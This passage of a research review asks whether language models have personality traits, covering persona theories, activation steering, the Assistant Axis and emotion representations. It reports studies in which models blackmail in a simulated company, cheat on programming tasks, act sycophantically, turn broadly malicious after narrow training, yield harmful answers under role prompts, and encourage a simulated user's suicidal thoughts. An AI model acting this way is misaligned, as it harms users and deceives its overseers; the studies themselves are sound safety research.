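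Congdon objects that prompting a model to be a villain immediately reverses its quasi-beliefs. He thinks a state so easy to reverse is really a prediction about the context, though he says a few preferences seem to persist across contexts, such as Claude models' concern for animal welfare. One reply is that a villain prompt replaces the speaker, so the old speaker's beliefs have not changed. This is a good reply only if beliefs are assigned to characters rather than to the model.

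### Are characters real?

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the stronger claim that characters in conversations exist and plausibly have minds, but take no position on whether the characters are conscious. They respond to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who called it an illusion that a user is talking to a single, lasting partner. Birch pointed out that ten replies in a conversation may come from ten copies of a model in ten data centers, connected only by the written record.

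Their argument uses a test from another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, under which a pattern in data is real if a description that uses it is more efficient than a complete list of the details. For example, users who have scolded an assistant for being condescending can predict that it will apologize profusely if it happens again, and they need to know nothing about the billions of numbers in the network to do so. If attributing beliefs and desires to the character makes such predictions efficient, accurate and reliable, then by this test the character has them.

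Keeling and Street consider two ways to avoid this conclusion. One is that the network is the real mind and only plays the character. In Dungeons & Dragons, a player's desire to portray a ruthless queen explains everything the queen's own desires would explain, as well as what happens when the player steps out of the role, so we don't need to attribute a mind to the queen. They think chatbots are different because no coherent mind is playing the character, and they cite the kind of notebook-like output that Marks and colleagues observed outside conversations.

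The other view is that users imagine the character, as Chuck in the film *Cast Away* imagines that a volleyball called Wilson is his friend. But Wilson does nothing that could prove Chuck wrong, whereas two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can send it and find out.

Keeling and Street reply to Birch that the character exists in the conversation and not inside any copy of the model, so one copy can replace another. In *The Princess Bride*, several men in turn take the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts, and the character continues as long as each can play him properly.

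A skeptic can reject Dennett's theory of mind, which Keeling and Street defend only as plausible, and still accept part of this argument, because a character could behave considerately in a regular and predictable way without having a mind. Dennett's test is also close to the second section's standard that a useful trait must summarize many separate tendencies.

The test, however, favors describing one shared persona over describing a separate character for each conversation. If an assistant is considerate in a million conversations, one description is much more efficient than a million. The coin-toss experiment also complicates the claim that there is no psychology behind the character. One preference that appears in a user's lines is more than we would expect from a neutral engine, though it is far from a coherent mind.

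### Is the assistant just one role among many?

The simulator view seems to imply that the assistant is a role like any other. A model can speak as a helpful assistant or as John F. Kennedy, and it uses much the same mechanisms for both. Critics object that the assistant role, unlike the Kennedy role, is also a fairly accurate description of the system that is speaking.

A model that really treated itself as Kennedy would be unable to sign a check or telephone his wife. It would also receive programming problems and be able to solve them in languages that did not exist in 1963. A model that treats itself as an AI assistant encounters what it would expect, including users, files and error messages. Training a model by letting it act and see the results should therefore favor an accurate self-model over a false one. Base models can also learn a good deal about language models from their training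 text, which gives them further evidence about what they are.

The objection still allows developers to invent much about an assistant. Before Anthropic named its assistant Claude, a model could not have been right or wrong about the name. Developers can also choose whether an assistant is playful or formal, because no programming task will show that the choice was wrong.

Agreeableness seems to be mostly invented. A model that wrongly claims it can run code will soon get an error, but one that calls itself patient may never get feedback on that. This would help explain why Blandfort and Pawar found that models' answers about themselves predicted their behavior no better than their answers about AI agents in general. So the assistant may well be a more durable role than Kennedy without having more accurate personality scores.

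A direct test would be to tell a model that it is Kennedy, train it on programming tasks for a long time and see whether it keeps the role. If it did, and worked just as well, the objection would be much weaker. Comparing internal activity might also help, but a person who believes he is Jesus probably uses much the same brain machinery as before, so failing to find a clear difference between the two roles would not prove that they are equivalent.

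### What should happen when something changes?

The candidates for what bears a trait make different predictions, which are easier to see if we add a term to the formula for the expected score:

expected score = Σ *p*(*c* | context, model) × [*s*(*c*) + *d*(model)]

Here *d* is the amount a model adds to the score of every character it plays. If *d* is 0.3 for one model and 0 for another, the first model's heroes and villains will all score 0.3 points higher than the second's. A trait belongs to the weights, in the demanding sense, only if *d* differs between models. To belong to the assistant persona, a trait needs only one character to have nearly all the probability in ordinary use. If the trait belongs to a conversation, each character's probability depends mainly on what the user and the chatbot have already said.

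| If the trait belongs to | and a prompt assigns another character | and the user starts a new conversation | and the developer replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| the weights | part of the trait remains in the new character | the trait returns | the trait may change, even under the same product name |
| the assistant persona | the trait largely disappears | the trait returns | the trait continues if the developer trains the same character again |
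| one conversation | the trait lasts only if the new character continues the old one | the trait is gone | the trait continues if the new model receives the transcript |

The evidence from changing the prompt favors attributing the scores to characters rather than to the weights. Serapio-García and colleagues wrote prompts that could move Flan-PaLM 540B across almost the whole scale, so any *d* must be small compared with the differences between characters, though the coin-toss experiment hints that it could be above zero. The evidence from changing the conversation best supports attributing the scores to the assistant persona. Tuned models kept a more stable profile across topics than their base versions did, and a profile that belonged to a single conversation would not recur in others. The topic can also matter, as the shifts in the early ChatGPT's values show.

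There is much less evidence about changing the model. Some products already send messages in a single conversation to different models, and Congdon expects that a conversation would stay coherent even if two models alternated tokens, though he has not tried it. Coherence would not show that a trait had survived the switch. To test that, researchers could have one model conduct the first half of a long conversation and another continue from the transcript, then compare how considerate the replies are before and after the switch. If the second model continued in the first one's manner, the trait would belong to the conversation. If it returned to its usual manner, the trait would come from its weights or its assistant persona. Researchers could tell these two apart by repeating the switch with two models that a developer had trained to present the same character.

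## Does anything inside the network work like a trait?

Anyone with a copy of an open model can record and change what happens inside the network while it generates text. Researchers have used this access to look for an internal factor that affects both questionnaire answers and ordinary behavior, as the causal account of traits requires.

### How researchers find a trait direction

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation, which has 4,096 entries in some small models. An activation is therefore a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space.

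To find a direction for agreeableness, a researcher has the model answer a set of questions as an agreeable character and then as a disagreeable one. Another language model usually checks that the replies really show the difference. The researcher averages the activations for each set of replies and subtracts one average from the other:

*v* = mean *h* (trait expressed) − mean *h* (trait not expressed)

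Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of a reply. The researcher can then measure how far any new reply lies along the direction:

projection = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖

Adding a multiple of *v* while the model is writing is called steering:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Suppose activations had only two entries, with an average of (3, 1) for agreeable replies and (1, 1) for disagreeable ones. The direction is then (2, 0). A new reply at (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5, closer to the agreeable average of 3 than to the disagreeable average of 1. Steering with *α* = 0.5 would move it to (3.5, 4).

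*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automated this procedure, starting from a written description of a trait, and applied it to sycophancy, hallucination and "evil". According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), these directions could detect changes in character caused by further training, and Chen and colleagues proposed steering during training to prevent such changes. Most later studies use a version of the same procedure.

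### Steering answers, choices and stories

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for directions in Llama 3.3 70B's activations that correspond to the Big Five traits. They had the model answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They recorded its activations as it answered other questions in character, and used regression to find the directions that best predicted the trait scores.

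Steering along the extraversion direction changed how the model described itself. When it had to choose five of ten statements that fitted it, its choices shifted from introverted statements to extraverted ones as the steering increased. Half of the ten statements came from outside the original questionnaire. But its answers to open-ended questions, such as one about a difficult decision, hardly changed. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect, and stronger steering turned the text into gibberish.

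In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) measured choices instead. They used Qwen 2.5 7B's replies to 50 moral dilemmas to find an altruism direction, then had the model play six economic games. In one, it received $100 and decided how much to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it, so the direction affected the model's decisions as well as its wording.

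However, steering toward forgiveness made the model's choices less forgiving in some games, even though it made the model sound more forgiving to a language-model judge. After a betrayal, for instance, the model talked about rebuilding trust but sent only about $30. A study that relies on a judge's impression of the text could therefore overestimate how much steering changes behavior.

Steering away from altruism had weak and irregular effects, and steering strongly away from it even increased some gifts. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale. *PERSONA* (2026) allows for this by extracting a separate direction for each end of each Big Five trait, ten in all.

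*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions* (Courtis and Hu, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a small number of active features. Each feature has its own direction, and many have a recognizable meaning. Courtis and Hu ranked 32,768 features of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by how much they differed between high-trait and low-trait text, then strengthened some and weakened others while the model wrote journal entries. The table shows how often judges confidently picked the steered text from a pair.

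| Trait | Language-model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

The search for the best settings penalized any loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test, but the text still became incoherent when the steering was too strong. Courtis and Hu did not test whether steering one trait changed the others. They caution that producing language associated with a trait does not mean the model has more of that trait in the psychological sense.

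Each of these three studies supplies part of the evidence that the causal theory of validity requires. Frising and Balcells changed questionnaire answers but found little change elsewhere, while the other two changed behavior or text without giving a questionnaire. Bozoukov and colleagues come closer to supplying all of it, because adding a single pattern affected both risky choices and how the model described its own attitude to risk. But this was a narrow tendency the researchers had trained into the model, not a broad trait it already had.

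### The main difference between characters

Lu and colleagues started from characters instead of traits. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles and asked each role the same 240 questions. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and analysts were towards one end, and figures such as bards and ghosts were towards the other. The default assistant was only 3 percent of the range from the consultants' end, but had intermediate positions on the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the other roles.

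They also repeated the analysis with 240 traits. Again one direction dominated, with *conscientious*, *methodical* and *calm* at one end and *flippant*, *mercurial* and *bitter* at the other. Similarly, four of the Big Five collapsed into one dimension in the survey by Zierahn and colleagues. Both results may reflect how closely a model resembles a typical assistant, although the survey compared different models rather than characters within one model.

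The axis affects behavior. When prompts assigned the model a character who would give harmful answers, the model gave them 65 to 89 percent of the time. It did so at most 4.5 percent of the time when asked the same kinds of question without the character. Steering the model toward the assistant end of the axis reduced the harmful answers, often because the model gave a harmless reply instead of refusing.

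Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a limit *τ*. If *v* has a length of 1, the rule is

*h*′ = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

With a limit of 5, a projection of 3 rises to 5, while a projection of 7 stays the same. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the work puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the effect could be smaller on new ones.

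The axis also affects self-description. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer base models as they completed sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Steering toward the assistant end produced more words such as *friendly*, *kind* and *helpful*. It also made Gemma describe itself as less extraverted and less neurotic, and made Llama describe itself as less open.

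One direction influenced both self-descriptions and behavior, which meets much of the causal theory's requirement. But the self-descriptions came from base models and the harmful answers from post-trained ones, and nobody gave the models a questionnaire, which was needed to complete the test. The direction also measures resemblance to the assistant, which is a mixture of many traits. The evidence favors the persona reading over the view that agreeableness is a separate cause inside the network. The effect on base models suggests that post-training built the persona partly from helpful human characters that the model could already simulate.

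### The features behind a harmful character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI also looked for a common cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model broadly harmful. They trained versions of GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered the original model with each.

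Ten features had especially strong effects on misalignment. The most influential, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the harmful versions behave better. The researchers limited this steering so that no more than 10 percent of answers were incoherent.

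This is good evidence that one internal feature can influence behavior on many subjects, but it does not control all of the misbehavior. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. None of the harmful models had a pattern of misbehavior that matched any single feature.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering individual features produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time in previously well-behaved models. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the kind of text behind the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Wang and colleagues likewise interpret the toxic persona feature as a simulated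 character with consistent traits. Both studies therefore support the simulated-character reading, and they add that further training can make one character much more prominent.

### Scoring a trait from activations

Questionnaire scores change with the wording of the prompt, so Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, proposed calculating them partly from activations. They prompt a model to show a trait strongly, to avoid it, and to answer neutrally. A language-model judge scores the first two sets of replies from 0 to 100, and the activations show how far the neutral replies lie along the line from low to high:

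*w* = ((*h*neutral − *h*low) · *v*) / (*v* · *v*), where *v* = *h*high − *h*low

score = *s*low + *w*(*s*high − *s*low)

If the judge gives the introverted replies 10 and the extraverted ones 90, and the neutral activation is 40 percent of the way from the introverted activation to the extraverted one (*w* = 0.4), the extraversion score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42. A second model with the same *w* that acts less convincingly might receive 30 and 70, and its score would be 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 46. The score therefore depends partly on how well a model can play the extremes.

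Ma and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using ten versions of the questions for each method. Their method's results varied least for every model and trait. The table shows extraversion results for two of the models, with standard deviations across the ten versions.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 |
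| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 |
| Judge's score for open answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 |
| Score from activations | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |

The activation scores are much more stable, but like the questionnaires, they rank Llama as more extraverted than Qwen, whereas the open answers rank Qwen higher. The open answers are the closest measure here to behavior. They varied a lot for Qwen, so they may be the ones that are wrong, but the activation scores could be stable without being valid. Some of their stability may also come from the method, since strong instructions to show or avoid a trait should push the judge's scores towards the ends of the scale every time. Ma and colleagues did not test whether their scores predict what a model does without prompting.

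### A trait of the model, or the idea of a trait?

A direction could represent agreeableness in anyone, a concept a model needs to write convincing characters. Steering along that direction would then make the current character more agreeable without showing how agreeable the model was to begin with.

The way researchers find and test the directions gives this objection some support. Frising and Balcells learned theirs from fictional characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looks for directions in models that are still learning to predict text, using descriptions of a third person, such as a malicious man called Alex who finds his neighbor's wallet. Courtis and Hu asked for the journal of "a person", and the steered entries mention coffee, spreadsheets and parents, so they describe an imaginary person's conscientiousness.

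The objection can also explain effects that look like evidence for traits. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that in 14 of 19 comparisons, changing a model's Big Five traits internally shifted its test performance in the direction that research on people predicts. Higher openness, for example, improved results on seven of eight tests. An internal trait could cause this, but so could a model's knowledge that people often describe curious characters as clever.

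Some directions do seem to depend on which character the model is playing. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a direction, studied by Gilg and colleagues, that tracks how much a model likes a task. For the default assistant, its activity is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model plays an evil character, the same direction becomes active for phishing. It therefore follows the current character's preferences, and this result gives no sign of a separate preference belonging to the underlying model.

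Sun and Zhang report a finding that counts against the simplest form of the objection. They found a second direction for how altruistic the model expected *other* players to be, and steering along it changed the model's predictions about others more than steering along the first did. The two directions overlap only partly, so the model does not use a single concept of altruism for everyone. However, the first direction concerns whichever player the model is speaking for, and that could still be a character.

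### Existence, default value, stability and prediction

The clearest finding is that trait directions exist and affect what a model writes. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) looked for directions for 53 traits, including the Big Five, in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, and usually found one. The existence of these directions is little evidence of personality, though, because any model that can write both kind and cruel characters must have some internal difference between the two cases.

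A trait would also need a default value, which is the model's usual position along the direction when nobody assigns it a character. Lu and colleagues measured this for the Assistant Axis and found that Gemma's default was closest to *calm* and *methodical*, while Llama's was closer to *patient* and *diplomatic*. When Zeng and colleagues measured behavior without steering, gpt-oss-20b strongly expressed seven of 19 general traits and Qwen3 only three, but both strongly expressed all nine traits concerned with carrying out tasks. These defaults could reflect real differences between trained personas, but they don't show that any of those differences would remain when the models play other characters.

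Stability across contexts is weaker. In simulated conversations, the three models in Lu and colleagues' study stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it when users confided emotional problems or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the model's position. In one conversation, a drifting Llama model eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version recognized the user's distress. A model that drifts could still have a trait, but only if it returned to a characteristic level. So far, the best evidence for such a level comes from ordinary tasks, where the assistant persona is also most secure.

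Some evidence suggests that internal measurements can predict behavior. When Lu and colleagues assigned a character in the first turn of a conversation, the model's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The character still mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the harmful versions of GPT-4o from the others. It also became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before any harmful answers appeared in the tests.

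Both predictions concern harmful behavior after researchers changed the character or the training. Agreeableness in ordinary assistants is a harder case, partly because each network has its own internal coordinates, so a projection of 2.5 in one model does not mean the same as 2.5 in another. None of these studies used activations to measure the default agreeableness of several unmodified assistants and then predict which would be more considerate.

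## Which human traits presuppose feelings, temperament or a body?

Researchers who look for neuroticism or extraversion inside a network need some idea of what each trait consists of. Psychologists have tied each of the Big Five traits in people to something more specific than a pattern of questionnaire answers, such as sensitivity to threat or reward. Some of these foundations seem to require a living body, while others may require only a system that pursues goals. A language model could therefore have a counterpart of one trait but not another.

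### Traits rooted in biology

In their five-factor theory, Robert McCrae and Paul Costa describe traits as inborn tendencies that develop through biological maturation, not life experience. They call habits, skills, attitudes and self-image "characteristic adaptations", which form as a person with certain traits reacts to the world.

Taken literally, this theory excludes language models, which have no genes and do not mature. A released model meets one of the theory's conditions better than people do, because conversations leave its weights unchanged. But those weights come from training on text and feedback, which is more like an upbringing than like biology.

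DeYoung (2014), in *Cybernetic Big Five Theory*, calls McCrae and Costa's five-factor account of traits incoherent. They accept that brain damage, drugs and even psychotherapy can change traits, so he argues that other experiences that change the brain must be able to change them too. Genes account for an estimated 40 to 60 percent or so of trait variation in self-ratings, and about 60 to 80 percent when several people rate each person, which leaves room for the environment. If DeYoung is right, we can't dismiss a model's tendencies just because it learned them.

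The developmental psychologist Mary Rothbart began her account of temperament with infants, who differ from one another long before they can describe themselves. She defined temperament as differences in reactivity (how easily and strongly events arouse a child's emotions, movement and attention) and self-regulation (how the child controls those reactions). Both have a basis in the child's biological makeup. Her three broad dimensions for young children, surgency, negative affectivity and effortful control, roughly resemble extraversion, neuroticism and conscientiousness. On this view, adult personality grows out of reactions such as crying and reaching for a toy. A language model develops in nearly the opposite order, since it learns adults' descriptions of emotion before anyone trains it to act.

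### Traits as settings of a goal-directed system

DeYoung's own theory leaves more room for nonbiological systems to have traits. It starts from cybernetics, the study of systems that pursue goals and use feedback to adjust what they do. Such a system activates a goal, selects an action, carries it out, interprets the outcome and compares it with the goal. Traits reflect lasting settings, or parameters, of the mechanisms that run this cycle. After a failed attempt, for example, one person may panic and another may try again because their settings differ.

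DeYoung describes these mechanisms in psychological terms and says the theory can be used without biological ones. A coding assistant that edits a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again seems to go through the whole cycle. The same model doesn't complete the cycle when it answers one questionnaire item in a fresh context, because it never learns what its answer led to. On this account, long tasks are a better place than questionnaires to look for a model's traits.

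However, the theory would have to change to cover language models. DeYoung counts as traits only reactions to kinds of situations found in human cultures throughout evolution, such as rewards, threats and other people. A later chapter, *Integrating Cybernetic Big Five Theory with the free energy principle*, places humans in a wider category of self-regulating systems but still describes traits in terms of evolved neural mechanisms. A researcher could replace the evolutionary condition with a requirement that nearly all assistants encounter the situations, as they do corrections and unclear requests.

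DeYoung's theory distinguishes general mechanisms from what a person has learned in particular circumstances. Being argumentative is a trait, for example, while being a trial lawyer is a characteristic adaptation. Applying this distinction to a language model is a harder problem, because the model's weights contain its general mechanisms and its learned strategies together. An assistant's patience may be more like a lawyer's professional manner than a trait, which would fit the assistant persona reading.

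### What each dimension needs

The table gives DeYoung's account of each dimension and some items from a common 50-item IPIP questionnaire that are hard to apply to a model.

| Dimension | What underlies it in people | Items that presuppose feelings, a body, possessions or company | What could remain in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | response to rewards | Feel comfortable around people; Talk to a lot of different people at parties | talking at length, taking the initiative |
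| Neuroticism | defensive response to threat and uncertainty | Get stressed out easily; Often feel blue | changes in its work after failure |
| Openness | exploring and using information | almost none | interest in unfamiliar ideas |
| Conscientiousness | protecting distant goals and rules from distraction | Leave my belongings around; Get chores done right away | finishing tasks, attention to detail |
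| Agreeableness | coordinating one's goals with other people's | Feel others' emotions; Have a soft heart | courtesy, cooperation |

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues note that models often refuse to answer personality items. Researchers can rewrite the items to suit models better, but removing the human content leaves out much more of some traits than of others.

Extraversion loses much of its content when applied to a language model. DeYoung divides it into assertiveness, which mostly reflects wanting rewards, and enthusiasm, which mostly reflects enjoying them. Extraverted people learn better when working for rewards, and several studies link the trait to dopamine. The "reward" developers give language models is a number used to adjust the weights during training, and a released model no longer receives it. An agent could still pursue goals more or less vigorously, a rough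 counterpart of assertiveness. Enthusiasm has no obvious counterpart except cheerful wording. Once the questionnaire items about parties, strangers and feeling comfortable are removed, the remaining extraversion items are mostly about talking a lot and starting conversations, and a chatbot usually waits for the user to start.

Some parts of agreeableness carry over to an assistant more easily than others. DeYoung thinks it is the only one of the five traits whose mechanisms are not needed for the basic cycle of goal pursuit, and that people have them because human survival depends on cooperation. He divides it into politeness, which restrains aggression and rudeness, and compassion, which involves largely automatic emotional concern. An assistant can clearly be polite. Compassion is harder to carry over, and so is the altruism in items such as "Take time out for others", because a person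 who does this gives up free time, which an assistant doesn't have. Sun and Zhang's economic games gave their model something to sacrifice, although the money was imaginary.

Openness transfers most easily because it concerns information, and language models process information. But some of its questionnaire items, such as "Have a rich vocabulary" and "Am quick to understand things", describe abilities, and DeYoung counts intelligence as part of the trait. Among language models, such items would mainly separate more capable models from less capable ones. Curiosity would need a different test, such as whether an agent looks into an odd result when its task doesn't require it.

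### Conscientiousness without a household

Three of the ten conscientiousness items concern chores or putting things away. Most of the others make sense for a model, including "Pay attention to details" and "Shirk my duties". DeYoung divides the trait into industriousness, which means putting distant goals ahead of immediate ones, and orderliness, which concerns following rules. Both apply well to long tasks. A coding agent could reasonably be called industrious if it kept working on the requested repair instead of drifting to an easier problem, and orderly if it kept following the project's rules.

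DeYoung's account of conscientiousness requires only that something could disrupt progress. An agent can be disrupted by irrelevant files, misleading instructions and shortcuts that would satisfy a test without solving the problem. This responds to the objection that people need conscientiousness because they have temptations, whereas an assistant may have no desires to suppress, unlike someone who studies for an exam while friends are at the beach.

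Conscientiousness is harder to separate from ability. A model that abandons a long task may have lost track of it, as a tired or confused person might. Researchers would need to compare models on tasks that all of them can complete and see which ones skip steps when nobody is checking. With that precaution, the trait seems to transfer fairly well to models as a description of how they work, and it doesn't assume that they have feelings.

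In people, though, the trait is related to emotion. Industrious people tend to be less neurotic, whereas orderly people tend to be somewhat more anxious. DeYoung suggests that defensive reactions interrupt progress towards distant goals but may make people follow rules more carefully. In a model with no counterpart of anxiety, industriousness and orderliness might therefore be related differently than they are in people.

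### Distress after repeated failure

Judged by the 50-item questionnaire, neuroticism looks like the trait least suited to transfer to language models, because all ten of its items describe feelings or moods. DeYoung, however, can describe its mechanism largely without them. When a situation doesn't match a person's goal or prediction, the person becomes less certain about what is happening and what to do. People high in neuroticism respond defensively to even small rises in uncertainty. They may panic or get angry, hesitate anxiously, or conclude that the goal is out of reach and stop trying.

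Assistants sometimes write as if they had emotions. Marks and colleagues describe Claude models that expressed distress at repeated harmful requests and joy after solving difficult technical problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning appeared to get worse at the same time. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage emotional language. They think the model predicts that a human in the assistant's position would express emotion.

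In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested nine models by giving each a task, often an impossible number puzzle, and rejecting its answers over several turns. Another language model rated the expressed frustration from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, Gemma 3 27B (an open model from Google) scored 5 or more over 70 percent of the time. Every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families did so less than 1 percent of the time. One Gemma reply included "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and others turned into incoherent capitals and rows of sad faces.

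Soligo and colleagues had base and post-trained models continue the same partly written replies to find out where the difference came from. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo showed similar levels of frustration. When the replies broke off before any emotional language appeared, post-trained Gemma introduced strong frustration in 6 percent of its continuations, compared with 2 percent for its base version and none for post-trained Qwen and OLMo. So post-training had increased the tendency in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo.

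This is better evidence of a trait-like difference between models than any neuroticism score. It comes from what the models wrote under pressure, and the difference appeared across different kinds of questions and tones of rejection. It also partly withstood prompting, since reassuring messages lowered Gemma's average frustration from 4.3 to 2 but 10.5 percent of its replies still scored at least 5. The difference arose in post-training, which favors the assistant persona reading, although Gemma's developers presumably did not want the persona to express such frustration over a puzzle.

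But all of these tests used repeated rejection, and neuroticism in people also covers reactions to danger, uncertainty and loss. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. Some of that rise may have come from the model imitating its own earlier apologies, which would be an effect of the conversation rather than a trait of the model.

Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to number puzzles, favoring the calm ones. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 to 0.3 percent across their tests, which included other kinds of questions. The drop on those other questions suggests that the frustrated replies had a common cause. Because the training changed the weights directly, its quick success doesn't show that the model had no disposition before it, even though a person's neuroticism does not disappear after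 280 lessons.

### Representations of emotion

A model could write distressed sentences without any internal state that affects the rest of its work. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and extracted a direction for each emotion from its internal activity. The directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For instance, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "terrified" direction became more active if the dose was dangerous, even with the rest of the message unchanged.

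The directions also affected Claude's choices. The researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used for chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) recounts a test in a simulated company, where making the model more "desperate" and less "calm" raised its rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 percent.

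Some of these effects extend to behavior we would associate with other traits. More "desperate" activity made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks, which loosely resembles the human link between neuroticism and low industriousness. Strengthening the "loving" direction made the model more sycophantic, and in one example it encouraged a user who believed their paintings predicted the future. Weakening that direction made it blunter. Researchers who leave emotion out of the study of language models might therefore miss something that also affects the models' conscientiousness and agreeableness.

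Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in the model. A person who has received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model's emotion directions mostly tracked whichever emotion mattered for the next few words. A separate attempt to detect a speaker's underlying emotion worked on invented dialogues, but in ordinary text it picked out passages with little emotional content. The model may instead refer back to earlier parts of the conversation and reactivate the emotion when it becomes relevant.

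A model without a lasting mood could still be neurotic, since even a very anxious person is sometimes calm. A better test is whether the model has a lasting tendency toward some states. Post-training made Claude's activity more "brooding" and "gloomy" and less "playful" and "spiteful", and the shifts were very similar on neutral and challenging prompts (a correlation of 0.90). This resembles a change in such a tendency, though the evidence comes from comparing one model before and after training.

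The setting may still belong to a character the model simulates. The same directions represented the emotions of the assistant, the user and people in stories, and activity was largely similar in the base model. This supports the view that the emotional machinery simulates characters, and that post-training adjusts how it works for the assistant persona.

### Describing, having and feeling an emotion

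A model could write "I am panicking" and keep working exactly as before. Another model could write calmly while an internal state made it cheat, so that the state played some of the causal role of desperation without showing in the text. We cannot tell from either case whether the model felt anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean emotional expression and behavior that depend on internal representations of emotion, and they do not claim that Claude feels them.

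Goldenberg and Gross think even this term is too strong. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They argue that Claude's representations affect its output like any other information in the context, without reorganizing how it processes things. They also doubt that a consistent direction for each emotion is evidence of emotion, since brain activity during fear varies considerably between people and occasions.

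Part of this criticism is convincing. Fear does much more to a person than change which of two activities they choose. But averaging over many stories always produces a single direction, so the method doesn't show that every instance of fear in the model is alike. An experiment on choices also doesn't show that attention stayed the same. A model's attention mechanism depends on its internal activity, so researchers could check whether a "terrified" model attends more to threatening parts of its input. Goldenberg and Gross would accept such evidence from a machine, since they already attribute emotions to groups of people, whose shared fear isn't located in any one body.

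Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that Claude has a limited form of functional emotion but argues that emotional character requires three more things:

- a body or something similar that the system must regulate, so that events can be good or bad for it
- continuity over time, so that emotional episodes add up to a history
- a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values

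These are reasonable conditions for moral character, which is Zare's subject, but DeYoung's account of personality traits requires less. In his theory, a threat is anything that makes a goal less likely to be achieved, so a system can face threats without having a body to protect. It can also have a stable tendency to react badly to them without remembering its past.

What a trait score presupposes depends on the trait and on what the researcher claims. A score for conscientiousness, openness or politeness could describe how a model works without referring to emotion, but a score for compassion or enthusiasm would require at least an internal state with some of the effects that the feeling has in people. Counting distressed sentences is enough to measure how often a model expresses distress. Calling the result neuroticism in DeYoung's sense also requires that failure or uncertainty trigger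 a state that changes what the model does next, and that some models enter this state more readily than others.

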